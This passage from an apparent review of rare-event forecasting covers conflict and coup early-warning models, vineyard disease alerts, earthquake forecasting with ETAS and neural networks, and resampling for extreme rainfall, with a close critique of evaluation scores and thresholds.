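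The yearly figures also have an unfair advantage because they use information that was not available in January. Many of the predictors come from the previous month, so a yearly probability for 2013 can draw on events up to November 2013. Unrest after a coup in July would raise the forecasts for August to December, and therefore the yearly forecast, even though the coup had already happened. This may help explain why the model based on protests had only the fifth-highest AUC of the seven by month (0.752) but the highest by year (0.986), although with eight events the ranking could also have changed by chance.

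Both columns are also optimistic because the researchers chose decision thresholds separately for the training, calibration and test periods, each time maximising the F1 score. The test thresholds therefore depend on outcomes that a real forecaster would not yet know.

Their forecasts for April to September 2014 are a better model for practice because they used only data up to March. Ukraine had the highest probability, 28%, followed by Bosnia and Herzegovina at 19%, Yemen at 10%, Egypt at 7% and Thailand at 6%. Ukraine's probability is equivalent to a constant risk of about 5% a month. The 20 highest probabilities add up to about 1.2, so if they were well calibrated, one or two of those countries should have had an irregular change. On 7 May, the day before the researchers delivered their results, Thailand's Constitutional Court removed the prime minister. The researchers expected this to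 count as an irregular change.

### Why current systems use short periods

The Violence and Impacts Early-Warning System (VIEWS), a project of Uppsala University and the Peace Research Institute Oslo, forecasts deaths by month for countries and for 55 km grid cells. Governments and aid organisations use such forecasts to decide where to try to prevent escalation or, more realistically, prepare for its consequences.

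von der Maase (2025), in *Next-Generation Conflict Forecasting*, sets out the case for such fine units. Wealth and political institutions change slowly, and researchers often measure them only once a year or less, so they can't explain why fighting starts in May and not in March. Records of past violence give the date and place of each incident, and in existing systems they are the strongest predictors. They may also stand in for things nobody measures locally, such as a ceasefire breaking down or a local authority losing control.

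His neural network, HydraNet, processes the monthly grids somewhat like frames of a film. It uses only past violence to forecast the probability and scale of three types of violence up to 36 months ahead, and he reports better results than earlier systems on every task. However, news reports are less useful for forecasting in such small units. They can reveal rising tension, but they mostly cover national events and contain little about a particular grid cell.

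ACLED's *CAST methodology* describes forecasts by four-week period instead of calendar month. ACLED, which records incidents of political violence worldwide, forecasts the number of battles, explosions and attacks on civilians in each of the next six periods, for provinces, countries and the world. It adjusts the forecasts so that the provincial numbers add up to the national total. Four-week periods are all the same length, whereas March is 11% longer than a normal February. ACLED issues new forecasts every week and counts the training periods backwards from the latest Friday, so the most recent period is always complete.

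ACLED forecasts a count of incidents, so it doesn't need to balance events and non-events. It trains boosted trees with a Tweedie objective, which suits outcomes with many zeros and a few large values. But every incident adds one to the count, including battles in which no one dies, so a province with ten skirmishes gets a higher total than one with a single massacre.

### When most places have no deaths

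The VIEWS challenge asked researchers for a probability distribution of deaths in each place and month, and attracted 24 entries from 13 teams. The organisers wanted users to see the small chance of a catastrophe as well as the most likely outcome, which is usually no deaths. The main score is the continuous ranked probability score,

$$\text{CRPS} = \int_0^\infty \left(F(x) - \mathbf{1}[x \ge y]\right)^2 dx,$$

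where $F(x)$ is the forecast probability of at most $x$ deaths, $y$ is the number of deaths that occurred, and $\mathbf{1}[x \ge y]$ is 1 if $x$ is at least $y$ and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better. For a forecast of a single number, the CRPS is the absolute error.

This is a sound score for probabilities, but it gives little credit for warning of rare disasters. Suppose each month has a 1% chance of 120 deaths and a 99% chance of none. A forecaster who always predicts zero gets an average CRPS of 1.2. A forecaster who gives exactly the right probabilities gets 1.188, only 1% better, even though only the second forecaster warns users of the danger.

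The organisers' simple benchmarks for 2018 to 2023 show the same difficulty. The table also includes a version of the logarithmic score that groups deaths into ranges such as 0, 1–2 and 3–5. Lower scores are again better.

| Benchmark | CRPS, countries | CRPS, grid cells | Log score, countries | Log score, grid cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always zero | 56.84 | 0.45 | 1.59 | 0.11 |
| Latest known month continues | 158.16 | 2.15 | 1.14 | 0.13 |
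| Values from the country's last 12 months | 49.36 | 0.51 | 0.65 | 0.09 |
| Values from the cell and its neighbours, last 12 months | – | 0.45 | – | 0.09 |
| Values from anywhere in the last 20 years | 56.17 | 0.45 | 1.14 | 0.11 |

For countries, forecasts based on recent history are clearly better than always forecasting zero. For grid cells, three of the benchmarks tie on the CRPS, although one of them includes the recent history of the neighbourhood. Forecasts based on recent history do better on the log score for grid cells. A few huge errors don't dominate the log score, but its top range starts at 1,001 deaths, so forecasts of 2,000 and 20,000 score the same.

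A few wars dominate the CRPS for countries. When the forecast was always zero, nine of the ten largest errors came from Ethiopia and Ukraine, six of them in 2022, and the tenth came from Yemen in November 2021. The forecast that violence would continue unchanged did worst in 2023, with a CRPS of 679, compared with 54 for always forecasting zero. The 2023 forecasts used data up to October 2022, when the war in Ethiopia's Tigray region was still extremely deadly. A ceasefire followed in November, which probably explains much of the error. A model can therefore do badly on the largest conflicts by missing either their start or their end.

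Mittermaier and colleagues entered a two-stage model. A classifier trained on all cell-months estimates whether anyone will die, and a second model trained only on cell-months with deaths estimates how many will. The many peaceful cell-months therefore cannot dominate the estimates of severity. But fewer than 0.4% of the 4.4 million cell-months used to tune the model had any deaths, which leaves at most about 17,500 to learn from, many of them from the same conflicts.

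The model beat the benchmarks with few exceptions, but by small margins. The researchers simulated forecasts of varying quality and found that, with so many zeros, small differences in score probably reflect substantial differences in quality. The model's advantage was clearest in countries and years with some violence. That is where users most need good forecasts, but choosing test cases by their outcome favours models that forecast more violence. A forecast of deaths everywhere would also look better without the peaceful cases. This is less of a concern here because the model also scored better on the full data.

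Overprediction is a problem for users, as an example in *The geometry of conflict* (2026) shows. In the first half of 2023, seven grid cells along the Kenya–Somalia border had more than seven deaths. VIEWS forecast 19 such cells, and another model, ShapeFinder, forecast eight. The VIEWS forecast looked like a blurred copy of the previous year's violence, and its precision was at most 37%, since no more than seven of its 19 cells could have been correct. ShapeFinder's total was nearly right, but it may not have chosen the right cells, and the example covers only one region over six months.

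### Outbreaks after a long peace

In a country that has been at peace, the benchmark based on the last 12 months of violence gives the same forecast as always predicting zero, so it can't predict the start of a war. Persistence missed every X flare after a quiet spell for the same reason. Hegre and colleagues report that even sophisticated models in an earlier VIEWS competition tended to miss outbreaks in previously peaceful places. On common measures, most of those models did worse than forecasting no change.

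Outbreaks are also rare, making up about 1% of observations in a widely used conflict data set, according to *New Approaches to Forecasting Civil Violence and Geopolitical Crises* (Soltani, Springman and Wibbels, 2025). A two-year test period may contain few or none, so the researchers test models over successive periods, always training on earlier data.

Some researchers think yearly data hide the warning signs of political violence, because arrests, purges or new restrictions on the press can build up within weeks. Using more than 120 million news articles, they measured 20 kinds of such events by month in 64 countries. They report that these data significantly improved forecasts of outbreaks, and that censorship, elections and declarations of martial law were among the useful predictors. The improvement comes from new information as well as finer time steps, so it doesn't show that dividing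 the old yearly data into months would help.

In the model of Beger and colleagues, Ukraine's monthly risk rose tenfold between November 2013 and February 2014, when President Yanukovych fled. A forecast issued each January would have missed the later part of that rise. *The Currents of Conflict* (2025) suggests that recent patterns matter most over short horizons. Its model, which uses only past violence, beat the best VIEWS combination for the first three months but fell slightly behind it over 36 months. Its AUC over the full period was 0.93, but its average precision was only 0.27, a gap that is common when events are rare.

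### Steadier estimates from longer periods

As with stock demand, yearly counts are less noisy than monthly counts relative to their average. Suppose a province averages three attacks a month, and the attacks are independent. The monthly count has a standard deviation of 1.7, or 58% of the average. The yearly count averages 36 with a standard deviation of 6, or 17%. Clustered attacks would make both counts noisier.

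If the true rate doubles in July, six attacks that month would be weak evidence of the change, because a province with the old rate has six or more in about 8% of months. Eighteen attacks over three months would be much stronger evidence, because the old rate produces eighteen or more in only about 0.5% of three-month periods. An analyst who waits for the yearly total won't see the change until December. Three-month totals show it by the end of September with little risk of a false alarm. Monthly counts might show it sooner but would produce more false alarms.

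Forecasters can also keep monthly predictors but lengthen the forecast window, as Beger and colleagues did with their six-month forecasts. New protests then change the forecast as soon as the data arrive, but the forecaster doesn't have to predict the month in which the government will fall. If the forecast is updated every month, one coup can count as an event in six consecutive cases, much as one onset did with Singh's stock-days.

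### Three forecast windows in a vineyard

A small study of vineyard disease offers a check outside politics. In *Event-Based Early Warning of Vineyard Disease Risk from Environmental Time Series*, Dimitrovski, Kitanovski and colleagues (2026) tried to forecast the start of a new period of mildew risk in windows 1–3, 3–7 or 5–10 days ahead. They trained on data from one vineyard from 2020 and 2021, chose decision thresholds using 2022, and tested on the eight events of 2023. The table gives the number of events detected, averaged over five runs except for logistic regression, with the F1 score in brackets. The TCN is a convolutional network for sequences.

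| Model | Days 1–3 | Days 3–7 | Days 5–10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 3 (0.30) | 6 (0.41) | 4 (0.16) |
| XGBoost | 2.6 (0.13) | 6.0 (0.56) | 4.4 (0.30) |
| LSTM | 5.6 (0.49) | 6.6 (0.56) | 6.2 (0.28) |
| TCN | 6.2 (0.48) | 6.2 (0.52) | 6.6 (0.31) |

The middle window had the highest F1 for all four models. Scores fell in the days 5–10 window, even though it is the longest and so has the highest base rate, which would normally raise F1. Its forecasts also had to look further ahead, which seems to have outweighed the benefit of a longer window. The test can't separate the two effects because the window's length and starting point changed together.

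Lengthening the window also brought more alerts. Logistic regression raised 16 for days 1–3, 46 for days 3–7 and 50 for days 5–10. Some of the additional detections in the second window may therefore reflect more frequent alerts. With only eight events, a difference of one or two detections is weak evidence.

A much simpler forecast, which used only the average frequency for each calendar month, did nearly as well. It detected six of the eight events at days 3–7 with 42 alerts. The event dates come from fungicide treatments rather than observed infections, so the models may have partly learned the grower's spraying schedule.

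The number of events also depended on how the researchers defined a new event. In the main analysis, a risk period counted as new only after at least five days without risk. A minimum of three days gave nine events in 2023, while seven days gave three, and the F1 of every model fell. Conflict researchers face a similar choice when they decide how long peace must last before renewed fighting counts as an outbreak.

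## Earthquakes: lowering the size threshold to gain examples

Forecasters of strong earthquakes can get more training examples by including weaker earthquakes. These extra examples are real events, unlike the synthetic ones SMOTE generates. But a model trained this way mostly forecasts earthquakes that do no damage.

Seismologists distinguish forecasts from predictions. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence and Geophysical Insights for Earthquake Forecasting* (Zhang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) defines a prediction as giving the time, place and magnitude of a particular earthquake, and a forecast as giving the probability of earthquakes within a stated area, period and range of magnitudes.

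### The Gutenberg–Richter law

Magnitude is a logarithmic measure of size, and each additional unit means about 32 times as much energy. The Gutenberg–Richter law relates magnitude to frequency. If $N(M)$ is the number of earthquakes of at least magnitude $M$ in some region and period, then

$$\log_{10} N(M) = a - bM.$$

The constant $a$ reflects how active the region is, and $b$ is often close to 1 (Zhuang and Sornette, 2026, *How to quantify earthquake predictability?*). With $b = 1$, lowering the magnitude threshold by one unit gives ten times as many earthquakes. Lowering it from 5 to 3.5 therefore gives a model $10^{1.5}$, or about 32, times as many examples. Only about one in 32 of them reaches magnitude 5, so recall over all of them is a poor measure of recall on large events.

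Real catalogues follow the law fairly closely. The Southern Californian training data in *EarthquakeNPP* (Stockman, Lawson and Werner, 2024) contain 12,426 earthquakes of at least magnitude 3 and 128,265 of at least magnitude 2, or 10.3 times as many. A Japanese catalogue for 1990 to 2016 has 2,387 earthquakes of at least magnitude 5 and 350 of at least magnitude 6, which implies a $b$ of about 0.83. With that value, lowering the threshold from 5 to 3.5 would multiply the number of examples by only 18.

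The gain also depends on whether seismometers detect the smaller earthquakes. A catalogue's completeness magnitude is the magnitude above which it contains nearly every earthquake. In *Evaluating Neural Probabilistic Forecasts of Sparse Earthquake Counts* (2026), Igilik estimates it at 4.5 for a catalogue of the Tian Shan and Pamir mountains in Central Asia, which has 722 earthquakes above that level. With $b = 1$, there should be about 22,800 above magnitude 3, but the catalogue has 1,607. Lowering the threshold to 3 therefore adds 885 examples instead of about 22,000, and their locations depend on where the instruments are as well as where earthquakes occur.

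### Forecasts for Japan at two thresholds

Kail, Zaytsev and Burnaev (2020) wrote in *Recurrent Convolutional Neural Networks help to predict location of Earthquakes* that lower magnitude thresholds make the classes less imbalanced, but higher ones are of more practical interest. They divided Japan and its surroundings into 50,000 squares about 10 km across and forecast whether an earthquake would occur in each square 10 to 50 days later. They made separate forecasts for earthquakes of magnitude 3.5 and above and for those of magnitude 5 and above.

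Their best neural network adjusted a simple baseline, the past frequency of earthquakes in each square.

| Score | Forecast | Magnitude 3.5+ | Magnitude 5+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | Network | 0.975 | 0.992 |
| AUC | Past frequency | 0.901 | 0.674 |
| PR-AUC | Network | 0.0890 | 0.00911 |
| PR-AUC | Past frequency | 0.052 | 0.00198 |

The abstract mislabels these figures. It reports the network's magnitude 3.5 scores as its magnitude 5 scores, and the network's actual magnitude 5 scores as the baseline's.

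The network's PR-AUC was about ten times lower at magnitude 5 than at the lower threshold, but relative to chance it was more than twice as high. A random ranking of the squares has a PR-AUC equal to the base rate, which fell by a factor of at least 24, since the error counts imply at least 78,800 events at the lower threshold and about 3,270 at magnitude 5. The lower PR-AUC therefore does not mean that the network ranked the squares worse.

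The model was still far from useful for warnings. At a decision threshold of 0.1, it caught 1,180 of the 3,270 events (36% recall) and raised 192,000 false alarms (0.6% precision). The baseline caught a similar number of events but raised about a million false alarms. Because the forecast windows overlap, one earthquake can count as more than one event. The whole 26-year catalogue contains only 2,387 earthquakes of that size.

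Kail and colleagues also tried class weighting, on a version of the network that did not use past frequencies. With equal weights, its AUC at magnitude 5 was 0.517, hardly better than guessing. Multiplying the weight of events by 100,000 raised it to 0.935. Moving the decision threshold can't change the AUC, so weighting improved learning, unlike in most of the clinical studies. But the weighted network's PR-AUC was 0.00133, lower than the 0.00198 from forecasting with past frequencies.

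Kail and colleagues trained and scored a separate model at each threshold, so their experiment doesn't show whether the extra examples help to detect strong earthquakes. To find out, they would have had to test the magnitude 3.5 model on earthquakes of magnitude 5 and above, or use it as the starting point for the magnitude 5 model, as the heatwave researchers did with milder heatwaves.

### How ETAS learns from small earthquakes

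The standard statistical model is the epidemic-type aftershock sequence model, or ETAS. Agencies in California, New Zealand, Italy, Japan and Switzerland have adopted it for their forecasts. In ETAS, every earthquake temporarily raises the rate of later ones, which raise the rate further in turn. Zhuang and Sornette give the version without locations, in which the rate of earthquakes of magnitude $m$ at time $t$ is

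$$\lambda(t,m) = \Big[\mu + \sum_{i:\,t_i<t} A\,e^{\alpha(m_i-m_0)}\,g(t-t_i)\Big]\; \beta e^{-\beta(m-m_0)}.$$

The bracket is the total rate of earthquakes above the smallest magnitude considered, $m_0$. It is the sum of a constant background rate $\mu$ and a contribution from each past earthquake $i$. That contribution grows exponentially with the earthquake's magnitude $m_i$ and fades with time according to the function $g$. If $\alpha$ is 1.8, an earthquake of magnitude 6 directly triggers six times as many earthquakes as one of magnitude 5. The last factor is the Gutenberg–Richter law written as a probability density, with $\beta = b\ln 10$.

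A forecaster can calculate the rate of earthquakes above a larger magnitude $M$ by multiplying the total rate by $10^{-b(M-m_0)}$, the share of earthquakes above $M$ under the law. Suppose ETAS forecasts 20 earthquakes above magnitude 3 in a region next week. With $b = 1$, it also forecasts 2 above magnitude 4, 0.2 above magnitude 5 and 0.02 above magnitude 6. If a strong earthquake then raises the forecast total to 500, the forecast above magnitude 6 rises to 0.5.

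A classifier with a lowered size threshold gives earthquakes of magnitude 3.5 and 6 the same label. The epidemic-type aftershock sequence (ETAS) model uses both to estimate the total rate, but it takes magnitude into account when estimating how many further earthquakes each one triggers, and its forecasts distinguish between magnitudes.

Including small earthquakes makes the estimated rate of large ones more precise, though by less than their number suggests. Suppose a region has had 316 earthquakes above magnitude 3.5, including 10 above magnitude 5. A rate based only on the 10 has a standard error of about 32%. Using all 316, with $b$ estimated from the same data, reduces this to about 20%, which is as precise as counting 24 large earthquakes. Most of the remaining error comes from $b$, so a reliable value from a wider region would help. For earthquakes above magnitude 6, of which the region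 has had only one, the standard error falls from 100% to 33%. These figures assume that earthquakes are independent, and clustering makes the real errors larger.

The threshold for the input data can also differ from the threshold for the target, so that small earthquakes add information without changing what counts as an event. Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling-law-informed neural point processes for earthquake sequence forecasting*, always forecast earthquakes of at least magnitude 3 but varied the minimum magnitude in the input data. Their model, a neural network that takes ETAS estimates as part of its input, forecast the timing of a 2016–2017 sequence in central Italy better than ETAS when it received earthquakes down to about magnitude 1.2. The advantage mostly disappeared when they removed earthquakes below about magnitude 2.3.

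### Neural networks against ETAS

Many machine-learning studies of earthquakes do not compare their models with ETAS. Zhang and colleagues surveyed about 140 papers and found that only 66.9% used any baseline, usually another machine-learning method or a constant rate. In one well-known case they recount, a neural network with 13,000 parameters forecast where aftershocks would occur. Mignan and Broccardo later matched its results with a two-parameter logistic regression.

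Stockman and colleagues built EarthquakeNPP partly because an existing benchmark for Japan had left out November 2010 to December 2011. The benchmark's creators considered the earthquake sequences in that period outliers, but leaving them out removed the magnitude 9 Tōhoku earthquake, the largest ever recorded in Japan. The benchmark also alternated training and test periods, so models could learn from aftershocks of the earthquakes they had to forecast.

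EarthquakeNPP uses Californian data from 1971 to 2021 and tests only on periods after the training data. None of the five neural models outperformed ETAS overall. Some forecast timing about as well as ETAS, and occasionally slightly better, but ETAS always forecast location better. The neural models did worst relative to ETAS during large earthquake sequences, probably because they received no magnitudes, so a magnitude 7 earthquake influenced their forecasts no more than a magnitude 3 earthquake. They did best in quiet periods, when ETAS assumes a constant background rate. A score averaged over all periods can therefore hide poor forecasts during large sequences.

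ETAS also forecasts poorly in those periods. After the magnitude 7.2 El Mayor–Cucapah earthquake of 2010, ETAS and the two neural models in the comparison all forecast too few aftershocks at first.

The hybrid model of Xiong and colleagues has since forecast timing better than ETAS in all five of the benchmark's catalogues. It was given earthquakes down to a minimum magnitude of between 0.6 and 2.5, depending on the catalogue, while ETAS was given only those above 3. Xiong and colleagues reasonably argue that ETAS needs complete data to work reliably, but the two models still had different information. The comparison also left out location, where ETAS had its clearest advantage.

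*EPBench* (Xu and Chen, 2025) instead tested predictions of individual earthquakes. Each model listed the earthquakes it predicted for three months in each of six world regions. A real earthquake of at least magnitude 4.5 counted as detected if a predicted one fell within two days and 150 km of it. A predicted earthquake with no such earthquake within those limits counted as a false alarm.

| | Real earthquakes missed | Predicted earthquakes that were false alarms |
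|---|---|---|
| ETAS | 0–25% | 97–99.8% |
| Four neural networks | 67–100% | 78–100% |

Xu and Chen conclude that ETAS detects nearly all events by predicting very large numbers of earthquakes. But they compare the models at very different alarm rates, which is like comparing two classifiers at different decision thresholds. ETAS produces earthquake rates, so a forecaster could make fewer predictions by keeping only the times and places with the highest rates. A fair test would compare the models' recall at the same number of predictions.

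The results also contain errors. In four cases, a network caught no earthquakes but fewer than 100% of its alarms were false, which is impossible under the benchmark's definitions.

A predicted earthquake of magnitude 4.5 can count as catching a real one of magnitude 7, because a match does not require the magnitudes to agree. Xu and Chen ran a separate test on earthquakes of magnitude 6 and above, without ETAS. In the region that includes the United States and Chile, adding data on the forces at the source of past earthquakes raised the best network's recall from 5% to 24%. Its precision fell from 3.3% to 1.4%, so it probably caught more earthquakes largely by predicting many more.

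### Weeks with many earthquakes

Igilik's study first appeared in May 2026, and a revision that autumn withdrew several of its claims. The study forecasts the number of earthquakes per week in 17 grid cells, each about 330 km from north to south. The revision's main test covers 144 weeks in each cell, or 2,448 cell-weeks in total, and counts earthquakes of at least magnitude 4.5.

The test on the highest counts concerns cell-weeks with three or more earthquakes. There were six, but ETAS had led Igilik to expect only 0.72, a shortfall by a factor of 8.3. Igilik had turned each ETAS rate into a Poisson forecast, which assumes that the earthquakes within a week occur independently. In reality, one earthquake early in the week can trigger several more. A negative binomial distribution allows for this by making the variance larger than the mean $\mu$:

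$$\text{variance} = \mu + \alpha\mu^2.$$

Here $\alpha$ measures the extra spread and is unrelated to the $\alpha$ in ETAS. At an average of 0.05 earthquakes per week, close to the average in these data, the probability of three or more is 0.002% under a Poisson forecast. With $\alpha = 5$ and the same average, it is 0.08%, which is 40 times as high. Adding one such parameter to ETAS raised the expected number of busy cell-weeks to 4.45, consistent with the six that occurred. Simulating the aftershocks within each week gave 5.47. The error therefore came from the Poisson assumption, not from the idea that earthquakes trigger others.

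The first version of the study used every recorded earthquake above magnitude 3, a threshold far below the completeness magnitude. Lowering the threshold this far added examples but hid most of the problem, since the ETAS shortfall there is only a factor of 2.8. It also reversed the result for a neural network with Poisson forecasts, which failed the test at magnitude 4.5 with all five random seeds (the starting points for training) but passed it with all five at magnitude 3.

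The results also depended on the random seed. The first version's main results came from a single seed, and five of the six differences between models changed sign when Igilik trained with other seeds. The first version also reported a 12.5% better CRPS for cell-weeks with at least five earthquakes. There were only six such cell-weeks, four of them in the same cell and three in consecutive weeks, and Igilik withdrew the claim.

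Igilik then froze the models and tested them on data from January 2024 to September 2026. Seven cell-weeks had three or more earthquakes, while Poisson ETAS forecast 0.39 such cell-weeks and the version with the extra parameter forecast 4.16. A magnitude 7 earthquake in January 2024 led to 45 earthquakes in one cell-week, twice the highest count in the training data. Allowing for busy weeks does not prevent a model from failing on inputs outside the range of its training data. A linear model with the same kind of extra parameter then forecast up to 9,957 earthquakes in a single cell-week. ETAS forecast 0.076 for the week after the 45, in which eight occurred, because Igilik had fitted it separately to each cell and that cell had never had a large sequence.

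These tests concern the number of earthquakes, not their size, so a week with three earthquakes of magnitude 4.5 counts as busy, but a week with only one of magnitude 7 does not.

### Can the size of the next earthquake be predicted?

ETAS assumes that an earthquake's magnitude is independent of all earlier earthquakes. Under this assumption, a burst of small earthquakes raises the chance of a large one only because it raises the chance of earthquakes of every size. If the assumption is right, no model can use the catalogue to predict whether the next earthquake will be unusually large.

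This dispute continues an older one. Zhuang and Sornette recount that Geller and colleagues argued in 1997 that useful, reliable prediction of individual earthquakes would probably never be possible. Wyss replied that this did not make earthquakes completely unpredictable, and a seven-week debate in *Nature* followed in 1999. Most seismologists now forecast probabilities, but they still disagree about forecasting size.

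*Earthquake magnitudes depend on seismic history* (Berman, Zlydenko and colleagues, 2026) provides part of the case that magnitudes are somewhat predictable. Its neural network predicts only an earthquake's magnitude, given the time, the place and the earlier seismic history. In Southern California, Japan and New Zealand, the network gained about 0.07 bits per earthquake over the Gutenberg–Richter law, which means it assigned about 5% more probability, on average, to the magnitude that occurred. For the main earthquake at Ridgecrest, California, in 2019, it gained 3.7 bits, or 13 times the probability. But it did worse than the law for a time afterwards, and for earthquakes above about magnitude 7 that followed the Tōhoku earthquake.

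Missing data could produce a similar result. Just after a strong earthquake, its vibrations hide small earthquakes, so the catalogue contains mostly larger ones. A network can learn this pattern and appear to predict size. Berman and colleagues tried to rule this out by scoring only earthquakes above an estimated completeness magnitude that varied over time. The gain remained, but the check depends on the accuracy of that estimate. In New Zealand, a Gutenberg–Richter law with a different $b$ in each area did slightly better than the network in one comparison, so some of the gain there may come from location instead of history.

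Zhuang and Sornette considered the matter unresolved in July 2026. In November, Sornette and Petrillo (2026), in *Earthquake magnitude dependence*, reported evidence that the frequency of triggered earthquakes falls slowly with magnitude up to the magnitude of the earthquake that triggered them, and more steeply above it. They fitted this model to Southern Californian data up to 2018 and tested it on 9,568 earthquakes from 2019 to 2022. Taken together, the observed magnitudes were $6 \times 10^{10}$ times as probable under this model as under one in which size depends smoothly on the triggering earthquake.

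That number is so large because it multiplies small gains over thousands of earthquakes. The average gain per earthquake was about 0.26%, or 1% compared with a local Gutenberg–Richter law. The model also did better on data from 2023 to 2025 without refitting, which is good evidence that the effect isn't just overfitting. But there were too few earthquakes above magnitude 2.5 to tell the models apart, so the results provide little evidence about damaging ones.

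Xiong and colleagues' model improved forecasts of timing but did not consistently improve on the Gutenberg–Richter law for magnitudes. TechNews' *預測地震有曙光？* (2026) describes another study, in *Nature Communications*, that found unusual patterns among small earthquakes weeks to months before some large ones but not before others. Such patterns could support a warning only if they rarely appeared without a large earthquake following.

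### When extra weight cannot help

If size really is independent of the inputs, giving large earthquakes more weight in training cannot improve the ranking of cases. Let $r(x)$ be the chance of an earthquake given the inputs $x$, and let $q$ be the share of earthquakes that are large, which is then the same for every $x$. If each large earthquake counts $w$ times, the weighted total for a case is

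$$(1-q)\,r(x) + w\,q\,r(x) = r(x)\,[1+(w-1)q].$$

The bracket contains no $x$, so the weight multiplies every case's total by the same number and doesn't change the ranking of the cases. As with undersampling, adjusting the decision threshold to match then gives the same alarms as without the weight. Resampling by size could change the ranking in the clinical example only because the two cases had different proportions of small and large events.

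In practice, the weights would probably make the model worse. Suppose the training data contain 3,162 earthquakes, 100 of them large. Weights that give the large ones as much total influence as the small ones make the estimates about as noisy as if there were only 390 earthquakes, because the 100 large ones determine half the result. The model then loses most of the precision gained by lowering the size threshold.

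The argument fails if the inputs contain information about earthquake size, as location may. If $b$ is 0.8 in one region and 1.2 in another, 6.3% of earthquakes above magnitude 3.5 in the first region reach magnitude 5, compared with 1.6% in the second. A classifier trained with extra weight on large earthquakes could learn to rank the first region higher. A forecaster can use the same difference in ETAS without any weighting by estimating $b$ separately for each region, provided that each has enough small earthquakes on record.

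## Heavy rain and storm outages: forecasting how large an event will be

Atmospheric measurements contain information about how much rain will fall, whereas the size of the next earthquake may be unpredictable. Drainage engineers need to know the amount of rain, and power companies want to know how many customers will lose power in a storm. Models for these problems forecast a number instead of a yes or no. The data are still imbalanced, because small values far outnumber large ones, which usually makes the forecasts too low at the peaks.

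### Why forecasts flatten the peaks

Most of these models learn by minimising squared error. If $Y$ is the amount of rain and $f$ is the forecast, the expected squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Y-f)^2\big] = \operatorname{Var}(Y) + \big(\mathbb{E}[Y]-f\big)^2,$$

which is smallest when $f$ is the average of $Y$. Suppose ten hours look identical to a model, and 2 mm of rain falls in nine of them and 30 mm in the other. The best forecast for all ten is 4.8 mm, which is 2.8 mm too high nine times and 25.2 mm too low once. Minimising absolute error instead leads to the median, 2 mm, which is even further from the peak.

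The less of the variance a model explains, the closer its forecasts stay to the mean. If the relationship is linear and the forecasts explain a share $R^2$ of the variance, the forecasts for outcomes four standard deviations above the mean average only $4R^2$ standard deviations above it. With an $R^2$ of 0.25, that is one standard deviation.

Such a model can still be well calibrated, since the hours with a forecast of 4.8 mm average 4.8 mm. Raising the forecast for the wettest hour without raising it for the other nine requires predictors that distinguish it from them, or better use of the existing predictors.

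A shortage of large events adds to the problem. Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *xTime*, blame underprediction mainly on this shortage and on neglect of the milder events that often precede extreme ones. They train separate models for several levels of rarity, separated at the 90th, 95th and 99th percentiles. Each model learns partly from the model for events one level less rare, much as the heatwave networks started from networks trained on milder heatwaves. Another component weights the models' forecasts. They report that forecasts of extreme events became 3% to 78% more accurate.

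### Resampling by size

Resampling requires cases to be sorted into events and non-events, but rainfall is continuous. The usual solution is a relevance function, which rates the importance of each value from 0 to 1. An expert can draw it, or software can derive it from a box plot by assigning 0 to the median and 1 to outliers, then fitting a smooth curve between them. Values with a relevance above a chosen threshold, often 0.9, count as extreme. The analyst then drops some ordinary cases, repeats extreme ones, or creates new extreme cases by interpolating between existing ones.

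The automatic version suits monthly rainfall better than hourly rainfall. If more than three-quarters of hours are dry, the median and both quartiles are zero. The standard box-plot rule then treats every wet hour as an outlier, so drizzle has the same relevance as a cloudburst.

SMOTE for regression interpolates the target along with the predictors. A synthetic case a quarter of the way from a 30 mm hour to a 50 mm hour gets a target of 35 mm. As with ordinary SMOTE, no synthetic value exceeds the largest on record. The two hours may also come from different seasons or decades, and the relationship between weather and rain may have changed from one to the other. One variant therefore interpolates only between cases in the same unbroken run of extreme values.

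In the example of ten identical hours, repeating the 30 mm hour until it appears nine times raises the average to 16 mm. The forecast for that hour is now 14 mm too low instead of 25.2 mm, but the other nine forecasts are 14 mm too high. On the original ten hours, the mean squared error rises from 71 to 196. Penalising underforecasts nine times as heavily as overforecasts would also give a forecast of 16 mm, without resampling. A forecaster who only wants an alarm could keep the original model and raise the alarm whenever it forecasts more than 4 mm. As with the clinical models, resampling is worthwhile only if it improves on these simpler adjustments.

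Moniz, Branco and Torgo (2016), in *Resampling Strategies for Imbalanced Time Series*, compared standard regression methods with and without resampling on 24 time series from six sources. They also tried selecting cases by date and relevance instead of at random. Resampling made forecasts of rare values significantly more accurate.

Oliveira, Moniz and colleagues (2019), in *Biased Resampling Strategies for Imbalanced Spatio-Temporal Forecasting*, added location. Their ten data sets include monthly rainfall, hourly wind speed, ozone and several kinds of air pollution, measured at 20 to 72 places. Between 2.4% and 8.6% of the values were extreme. For each case, they calculated a sampling weight

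$$W = \alpha W^T + (1-\alpha)W^L + \varepsilon,$$

where $W^T$ is higher for recent cases, $W^L$ is higher for cases far from any other extreme value at that time, $\alpha$ sets the balance between them, and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that gives every case some chance of selection. Undersampling therefore tends to keep ordinary cases that are recent or far from the action, while oversampling tends to repeat extreme cases that are recent or isolated.

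They scored forecasts with versions of precision and recall adapted to continuous values. Their recall is

$$\text{recall}_u = \frac{\sum_{\text{forecast and outcome extreme}} (1+u)}{\sum_{\text{outcome extreme}} (1+\phi)},$$

where $\phi$ is the relevance of the outcome and $u$ is the usefulness of the forecast, from −1 to 1. If ten outcomes have a relevance of 1 and the model forecasts extreme values for six of them, each with a usefulness of 0.5, this recall is 9/20, or 45%, compared with an ordinary recall of 60%. Precision works similarly, and an F1 score combines the two.

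The table gives each treatment's average rank by this F1 score across the ten data sets and three learning algorithms. A rank of 1 is best and 5 is worst. "Weighted" means the sampling used $W$.

| How the settings were chosen | No resampling | Random oversampling | Weighted oversampling | Random undersampling | Weighted undersampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the training data | 4.60 | 3.07 | 2.37 | 2.67 | 2.30 |
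| Fixed in advance | 4.53 | 2.77 | 2.73 | 2.57 | 2.40 |
| Best on the test data | 5.00 | 3.07 | 2.27 | 2.93 | 1.73 |

Forecasting without resampling ranked last on average, however the settings were chosen. The evidence that weighted resampling improves on random resampling is weaker. The weighted methods had 25 possible combinations of settings and the random methods had five, so the last row favours the weighted methods. The significance tests appear to use that row, yet most differences between weighted and random sampling were not significant. With settings fixed in advance, the difference nearly disappears for oversampling.

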